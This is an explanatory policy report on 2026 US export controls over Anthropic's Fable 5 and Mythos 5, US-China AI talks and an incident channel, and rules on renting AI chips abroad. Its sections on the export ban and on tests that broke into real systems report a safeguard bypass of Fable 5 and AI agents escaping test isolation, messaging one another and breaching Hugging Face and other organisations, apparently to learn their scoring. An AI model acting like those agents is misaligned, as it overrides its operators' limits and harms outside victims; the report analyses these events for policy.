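Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

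The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that recalling a model over such a narrow problem would halt new releases across the industry if it became the general standard.

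Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more detail. Fable 5 had identified a number of flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but Amazon and the government had the original report and could repeat the tests.

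Lutnick gave a different kind of reason in his letter, writing that officials feared the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If Anthropic's tests are right, China's military could already get the ability that Amazon had uncovered from a Chinese company. A better argument for caution was that Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities underneath its safeguards, and a stronger technique might have unlocked them, though Anthropic said nobody had found such a technique.

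General alarm about hacking is at least as likely an explanation for the pressure on Anthropic as retaliation. Some observers could reasonably suspect retaliation because, earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. But the White House also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

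### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

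Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public comment, and Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For these reasons, Lawfare found the legal framework at least "facially plausible" before the letter became public.

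It is unclear whether Anthropic "releases" any technology when a customer uses its model. The customer types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Companies read BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as saying that using software over the internet isn't an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

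Commerce could answer that giving a rival access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the rival can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, but the export rules expressly allow companies to give that version to foreigners in the United States without treating it as an export. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't matter there, it's hard to see why it should matter for a chatbot.

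The scope of the letter was even harder to defend, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress had already written to the department about what they called a "significant new application of export control authorities" (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

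The answer matters a good deal for policy towards China. If using a model over the internet is an export, BIS might claim that renting chips in a foreign data centre is one too.

### Why access returned

The Commerce Department lifted its controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but it returned first because officials knew who would be using it.

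Lutnick's stated reason was that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that reads requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them very strong. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

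Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Washington thus used a mandatory order to get more of the cooperation that Trump's June order had left voluntary. Testing was still voluntary in law, but developers would probably hesitate to refuse it after seeing a competitor lose its best product.

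### Why a model is harder to control than a chip

The episode was the first known US export control on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The export control methods used for chips are poorly suited to closed models.

| | Advanced chip | Closed model used over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | A product, once | Questions and answers, all the time |
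| Whom the seller must check | The buyer and the destination | Every user, including foreign staff in the United States |
| How a company knows it needs a licence | Published performance thresholds | A private letter |
| If Washington changes its mind | It can't recall chips already sold | The developer can cut off access within hours |

The last row shows the only real advantage. BIS could switch off Fable 5 everywhere in an evening, whereas when it decided in 2023 that the A800 was too powerful, it could stop new sales but couldn't retrieve the chips that Chinese companies had already bought.

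But the order mostly affected people it wasn't meant to stop. Anthropic didn't sell access to Claude in China, so the customers who lost Fable 5 were in the United States and other countries where it did business. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. A rule about nationality could also only stop people who gave their real nationality, and a Chinese spy would have used a false identity, as Anthropic says the GTG-1002 hackers did in 2025.

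Greenberg Traurig also notes that many companies reach a model indirectly, through a sales platform or a programming tool that passes requests along, and might not know that a foreign employee is using it. A company in Germany that had built its software on Fable 5 learned in June that Washington could remove the model without warning, whereas an open-weight model from China cannot be removed this way. This worked against the administration's effort over the previous year to persuade the world to build on American AI.

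Mayer Brown suggests a narrower approach, in which BIS would identify the technical abilities that concern it and publish a control on them that applies to every developer. This would work more like the chip rules, but BIS would still have to define a dangerous level of hacking ability, which is much harder to measure than the speed of a chip.

### Tests that broke into real systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI let METR, an American research group, investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had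 breached three real organisations since April during badly configured tests.

Trump's June order was poorly suited to these accidents. It told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main hacking statute generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The order's testing arrangement starts no more than 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, and a developer may run its own dangerous tests well before that.

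In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed that the agency was investigating the large AI companies. The FTC investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach probably did not prompt it.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter went further and called on the US government to support international work on pacing, which means controlling how fast developers advance the frontier, for example by slowing down when safety work falls behind. The work would have to be international because a country that slows down alone gives up its lead. Governments would need to agree on what to limit, such as the computing power used in a training run, and find a way to detect secret violations. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are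 training a new model or answering customers' questions.

American policy that summer went in the opposite direction. Trump had already said that it was hard for competitors to agree on guardrails, and his June order praised his administration for cutting "bureaucratic constraints" on developers. His government had been willing to stop one company from offering a finished model, but it had not proposed limits on how fast anyone could develop new ones.

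### The argument over talking to Beijing

Supporters of the new dialogue argued that the United States would learn something from it even if the two sides agreed on nothing. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July that Washington learns from talks where China is going with AI and how well it is doing (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She called this "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". The questions Chinese officials ask may also reveal which dangers they take seriously.

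Chu said that contact helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Chinese officials took that seriously, they would have a good reason to send people who know very little, which could make the talks less useful. China would also learn about American weaknesses, and American companies publish much more about their safety problems than Chinese companies do, so it's not obvious which side would gain more from a frank conversation.

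Preventing a crisis is a stronger reason to talk, and the July breach shows how slowly the facts can emerge. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have told Beijing the truth for about a week, though a working channel would at least have let American officials say they were investigating. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's forum, wanted to go further and consider giving China access to defensive help, so that a major country wasn't left out of efforts to protect infrastructure. That would be hard to reconcile with the June order, in which Washington treated China as likely to misuse the same tools.

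Sceptics feared that Beijing would use the talks to delay American action, because each planned meeting would give Washington a reason to put off penalties that might upset it. Events since May give them some support. For example, the White House threatened sanctions over distillation, but none had been imposed by mid-October. The trade truce could explain this restraint just as well, since both governments wanted trade in rare earths to continue. And the prospect of talks didn't stop the White House from publicly accusing Moonshot in July.

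They also objected that China would demand concessions, above all on chips, as it had in Geneva. The H20 deal had since given Beijing some reason to think Washington might make them.

The sceptics' best point was that neither government could enforce the other's promises. Neither can inspect the other's models, and no court would hear a complaint about a breach. Even a hotline can fail if one side does not answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had set up lines for such emergencies.

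How much this matters depends on the promise. A pledge not to train a dangerous model is nearly worthless without inspection, because breaking it could bring a large advantage and the other side might never find out. But a country has a selfish reason to keep a promise to warn the other government about a runaway system, because staying silent risks retaliation for an attack it never ordered. The sceptics therefore have a good case against broad safety norms with China but a much weaker one against an emergency channel, which is also the easiest thing to negotiate.

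By 11 July, nearly two months after the summit, the two governments had announced few details of the dialogue. Xi was due in Washington in September.

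## The Washington summit and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, September and October 2026

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September 2026 for his first state visit in 11 years. In the weeks before, the heads of several American AI companies had asked for tighter limits on their own industry, and President Trump had turned them down. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their announcements of both were nearly identical but used different names for the technology.

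### The companies ask for limits

Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and its rivals of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

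A company can admit evaluators on its own without losing much, but slowing down works only if foreign rivals do it too. Amodei therefore argued that stricter regulation would need cooperation between the United States and China. He also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, and Beijing seems unlikely to agree to both.

By 14 September Trump had answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president can act quickly against a model, as when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to an Anthropic model in June. But he has to know about a problem first, and no federal law required a company to tell him that one of its systems had escaped during a test.

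Trump also called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each government sees a call to slow down as a trick that benefits the other.

### AI at the trade talks

The two governments had been planning AI talks since the Beijing summit in May. The talks would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political discussions.

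On Sunday 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York to discuss economics and trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI a single sentence at the end. The Americans seem to have taken AI more seriously. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

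Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. That fear may explain some of the timing, but it doesn't explain why the US proposed a warning line, which would not help a country win the race. A more likely reason for the proposal is that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July.

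Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test AI models are usually not the ones with the power to make decisions. Bessent and He had considerable authority, which probably helped them agree on a channel within days, unlike the officials who met in Geneva in 2024. But neither could be expected to write the technical rules.

### What the presidents said

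Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the meeting that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also."

He was partly right, because Beijing had also rejected deliberately slowing AI down. But Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). According to the Chinese account in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, he said in the talks that China and the United States should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent misuse. The remark about guarding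 against each other sounds like a polite version of China's usual complaint about chip controls.

Neither president proposed a rule. Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did, but "human control" commits China to very little until someone specifies which decisions a person has to make.

### The two texts side by side

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The next day China published a list of eight results, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The sixth result concerns drug enforcement, the seventh AI, and the eighth two giant pandas.

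| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
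| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American choice, but writes "AI" |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly settled the wording together. This is much better evidence of an agreement than the two governments gave in May, when the White House left the AI talks out of its fact sheet. The White House also said the wider relationship rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In May it had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity, so Beijing seems to have got "respect" added.

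Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, probably because they counted the New York talks as an earlier one. The American wording, "by November", would also allow a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording specifies November. The difference hardly matters in practice, because both leaders planned to attend the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported.

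The purpose is modest, since officials can "exchange views" without having to agree on, test or stop anything. Bessent had said in May that he wanted to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, and Xi spoke in Washington about misuse, yet neither government included this in its text, perhaps because of the difficulty over open-weight models. Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda, but neither text's passage on AI mentions distillation. Neither passage mentions chips either.

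China separately listed another result, an agreement by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government connected the memorandum to the AI channel, although an AI accident involving a warship or drone could concern both.

### What Beijing thinks of "super intelligence"

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that is far better than people at almost everything, and Coxon used it in roughly this sense. Trump uses it for AI in general, which includes simple software such as spam filters. He thinks "artificial intelligence" is a poor name. On 22 September he announced that his administration would say "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications, according to Gulf News' *China responds to Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push after Xi meeting*.

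After the talks, Trump wrote that Xi, "like almost everyone else", seemed to like the new name. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use it. But a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

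*美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (赵, 2026) quotes the Chinese original, which uses the word *tifa*, meaning an official wording. Respecting another government's *tifa* doesn't mean adopting it, and the spokesperson said "artificial intelligence" in the next sentence. Beijing avoided contradicting Trump without giving up its own term. The White House's claim about the name is therefore the weakest part of its account.

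The name could cause trouble later if a future administration goes back to the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". An American official could then argue that a break-in by a fairly simple AI agent wasn't an "SI incident". The Chinese wording avoids this problem.

### How an incident channel would have to work

Neither government has published rules for the channel. Stan pointed out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define "incident", and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

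The case for having one is that, in an atmosphere of distrust, a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has warned of this, and American officials share the worry. At least one such accident has already happened, in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had good reason to suspect one if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

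The channel connects governments, so a company would first have to tell its own government about an incident. American companies have no general federal duty to do this. California normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a crisis could be over by then. China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours since November 2025, so the Chinese government would probably learn of an accident in China sooner than the US government would learn of one in the United States.

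The victim also needs to be able to use the channel, because a company may not know what its own agents have done. In July, OpenAI didn't know for several days. If a Chinese agency could ask "Is this yours?", American officials could start calling the companies immediately.

**What counts as an incident.** The American proposal in New York covered incidents that amount to national security threats. This excludes trivial faults, but it lets each government decide what threatens the other. An American official might consider a break-in at a Chinese software company a commercial matter, while Beijing saw the company as part of its critical infrastructure.

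The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a better test. Governments adopted it in 1986, after the Soviet Union took about two days to admit the Chernobyl disaster, and both the United States and China belong to it. It requires a country to notify others when an accident has released, or may release, radiation that crosses a border and could affect another country's safety. An AI version could require each country to notify the other whenever a system acts outside its operator's instructions and reaches the other's computers. That would cover the Australian case, but not distillation, disputes about open-weight models or deliberate spying, which no government would report anyway.

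A short, useful first message could say that the system is American, that nobody ordered the intrusion, and that the operator is shutting the system down. It would also list the internet addresses the system is using so that the victim can block them. None of this would reveal the model's weights or how it was trained.

The difficulty is that a government which had ordered an attack could send the same message. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects Washington to call and claim an accident in 80 per cent of real accidents, and in 40 per cent of attacks. If the call comes, the chance that it really was an accident rises to:

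(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

So a denial alone helps a little. If the caller also sends records of the agent's activity that only 5 per cent of attackers could fake convincingly, the same calculation gives 94 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the channel would need to carry evidence as well as assurances. Companies would have to keep good records, and they may not want a rival government to read them.

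The line needs someone on duty at all hours who can understand a message and knows whom to alert. In Washington, the relevant knowledge is spread across CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and the government's cybersecurity agency, among others, while Treasury has led the negotiation. The State Department would be a sensible place to host the line because it already runs a round-the-clock centre that exchanges arms control notices with other governments. China would need an office that can reach both its internet regulator and its military.

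The person who answers should also be able to get the system switched off. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in June, but it did so by using export law to restrict who could use them. It's much less clear which law would let an official stop a company's internal test.

### The comparison with a nuclear hotline

Some have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, Berkowitz reported. Washington and Moscow agreed on their direct line in 1963, after messages between their leaders had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The line carried typed text rather than speech, and operators tested it constantly. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate.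 He was explaining an alarming movement before the other side could misread it, which is quite close to the purpose of an AI incident channel.

The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse.

| Crisis | Contact available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | A line between the presidents, agreed the year before | Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for about a week |
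| Collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The presidents' line and the US embassy | Chinese officials did not answer the ambassador's calls for hours |
| Chinese fear of an American attack, October 2020 and January 2021 | Calls between senior officers | General Li Zuocheng took General Mark Milley's calls |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | A defence line opened in 2008, and regular military talks | China cancelled several of the talks |
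| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | The same defence line | China's defence minister declined the call |

The telephones worked in all of these cases, but Chinese leaders often chose not to talk. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials see a hotline as something to use when relations are at their worst, while Beijing has often treated answering as a favour it can withhold. Chinese officials may also need time to agree on a position, and a junior officer who answers has little freedom to say anything.

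The calls in 2020 and 2021 are more encouraging. Milley, the most senior American officer, called Li to say that the United States was not about to attack. There was no public quarrel to settle, and Milley wasn't asking Li to admit anything. An American who called to say "one of our systems is in your network and we are stopping it" would be in a similar position, and Beijing would have an obvious reason to listen. The channel will probably work less well when the warning has to come from Beijing. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, Beijing would have to disclose something embarrassing while American politicians demanded retaliation.

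The nuclear comparison also fails because a leader knows whether he has launched a missile, while a government may not know that an AI agent is active, and the people who can find out work for a private company. The intrusions at Hugging Face went on for about three days, so officials would have more time than the roughly half hour a long-range missile takes to arrive, but they would start with much less information. A desk of engineers exchanging technical notices would be more useful than a line between presidents, at least until an accident became a crisis.

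Politics could still interrupt the dialogue, because the same officials handle AI and trade. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, but the two countries agreed to extend it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If the truce collapsed in January, Beijing could easily stop answering messages about AI too.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls on their AI work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but it has no legal force.

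The measures resemble the way American companies oversee their accounts. Managers set up controls, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. An outside auditor checks whether the controls work and reports to a committee of directors who don't run the company day to day. An AI company might require two people to approve any test that connects an agent to the internet. The auditor would check a sample of tests to see whether both people had approved each one.

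But the law makes companies do this with their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a board to inspect the auditors. No comparable law applies to an AI company that breaks the accord. Financial auditors also work from detailed standards developed over decades, while AI auditors have no settled way to decide whether a model is safe enough. And an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

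Signing still has some consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a firm that publicized its auditor and then ignored the auditor's findings. A board committee also makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them about a danger.

The accord adds less to earlier commitments than the ceremony suggested. Of the six companies, all but xAI had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. Those mostly concerned testing models before release, while the accord concerns how a company is run, which is more relevant to accidents during training and testing like those of the summer. The accord is also voluntary, although Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for stricter regulation of frontier development that month.

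American officials can now tell China that the leading American companies have accepted outside checks, though still not that the law requires them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how far the government should oversee AI.

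American officials would therefore go into the November exchange with China before their own government had decided what to oversee at home. They could describe the accord and CAISI's voluntary tests but couldn't say whether either would still be policy in the spring.

Clayton's position gives the force access to secret intelligence about foreign AI programmes and attacks on American companies. It may also draw the force's attention towards foreign threats, since intelligence agencies mostly study foreign adversaries. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began inside American companies and involved no hostile actor. The Federal Trade Commission's seat on the force should help it watch for domestic risks too, since the commission was already investigating the large AI companies.

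The force could recommend making it mandatory to report AI accidents to the government. That would be its most useful contribution to the incident channel, because the US can't warn China about an accident it doesn't know about. But Trump had just promised never to "stifle" AI, so any proposal for new rules would have to overcome his objections.

### Whether the policy changed

The administration says it didn't. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that the United States was committed to "diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" but that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He again rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He had told the UN Security Council much the same thing a year earlier. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, not to govern AI.

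This account is convincing on domestic policy. The administration opposed mandatory safety rules for AI developers in 2025 and still opposed them in October 2026. The accord is voluntary, and the force is only advisory. Even the incident channel has a precedent in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for agencies to prepare for AI failures inside the United States.

The administration's position on China has changed more than Kratsios acknowledged. In 2025 it spoke about Chinese AI almost entirely as a threat. By September 2026 it had itself proposed the warning system and listed the dialogue among its achievements. This returns to the Biden administration's view that the two countries share some of the danger, though an economic official is now in charge and the aim is narrower.

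Conservative critics feared that Washington would give away too much. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper published two weeks before the summit, Harding (2026) advised officials to be sceptical of any guardrails they could not enforce or verify, and opposed any deal that weakened controls on advanced chips. His objections largely do not apply to the September agreement, because it contains no guardrails and neither government announced a concession on chips in return.

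Those who wanted more could complain that it does nothing about the speed of development, which Amodei and the others had wanted addressed. Xiao wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) at Tsinghua University three weeks before the summit. She wanted practical cooperation alongside competition and found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks. By her standard, the summit was a decent start. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the visit as a whole produced no major breakthrough but did set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

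Harding also proposed judging the summit by what the two governments carried out afterwards, not by how many agreements they announced. He had reason to be wary, because the Chinese soybean purchases promised in May had only recently picked up, and the Boeing sale was reportedly in trouble. For the incident channel to pass his test, each government would have to name an office, agree on what to report and send a test message that the other side answers.

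## The Shenzhen summit and human control of military AI, November and December 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American view of the new dialogue in New York on 10 November 2026, a week before he travelled to China with President Trump. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes contact between the two countries, that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

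He justified his warning to "harbor no illusions" about China by saying that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". He also said Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", meaning it would depend less on China for critical goods but keep trading with it.

The speech contained little news about the incident channel. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent says the two countries have begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue" and are still setting up the direct line for warnings. The White House had announced the line more than six weeks earlier.

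### Why Treasury speaks about AI risk

Bessent's interest in AI risk grew partly out of his responsibility for banks. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix flaws in their software and planned to do the same with regional and community banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A criminal who could break into a large bank's payment system would be a problem for Treasury, which helps explain why Bessent's first stated aim for the talks with China was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

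Treasury also leads the trade talks and runs most American financial sanctions, so Bessent can offer Beijing incentives and threaten penalties. But he depends on CAISI for any testing practices he promises to exchange, and on the Pentagon for any limit on military AI.

In May he said he didn't think there would be AI discussions if China were leading the race. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world". By November he was talking about an exchange. That is more polite and may be more realistic, since Chinese officials are unlikely to keep attending if they are only there to receive American standards.

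### The rule on renting chips abroad

On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule on remote access to AI chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company, even for use outside China. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to any company with a parent in China. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other companies' data centres, including some in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. For example, a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

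BIS now requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will give a company based in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that BIS has used for chips since 2023. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s (TechCrunch put it at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, but could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in roughly five months. The limit is therefore far too low for a Chinese company to train a frontier model, but high enough for a good deal of useful work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced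 AI Chips* (2026) calls it "notably low" and points out that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

A second control in the rule applies to shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will reach forbidden users.

| | Data-centre control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
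| What requires a licence | Giving more than 12 million units of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Sending the chips there at all |
| American companies | No exemption | Exempt if the supplier reports each month |
| Other exemptions | Systems used only to recommend products or content | A few existing exceptions |
| How BIS decides | Case by case | Case by case |

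Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The other law firms' summaries name only the five countries, so it is uncertain whether the requirement applies to the Emirates.

The data-centre control covers advanced chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS adds up the computing power across linked sites that share work, so a landlord can't split one big order between two buildings. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted company. A developer in Beijing therefore can't just hire a firm in Singapore to do its training. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier is "presumed to know" about the forbidden use,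 according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Companies could still get around the control. A company could rent slightly less than the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres, which would be useless for a single training run but fine for answering customers' questions. The exemption for recommendation systems suits online shops and social media companies, whose software ranks products or videos, but the same chips can also train a chatbot. BIS would need honest records from the data centre to know that they hadn't. The control apparently doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because no export takes place.

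Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a 90-day grace period, running from the effective date to 17 February 2027, for data centres already renting to Chinese companies to obtain a licence. Little of the rented computing power therefore had to be withdrawn before the end of 2026.

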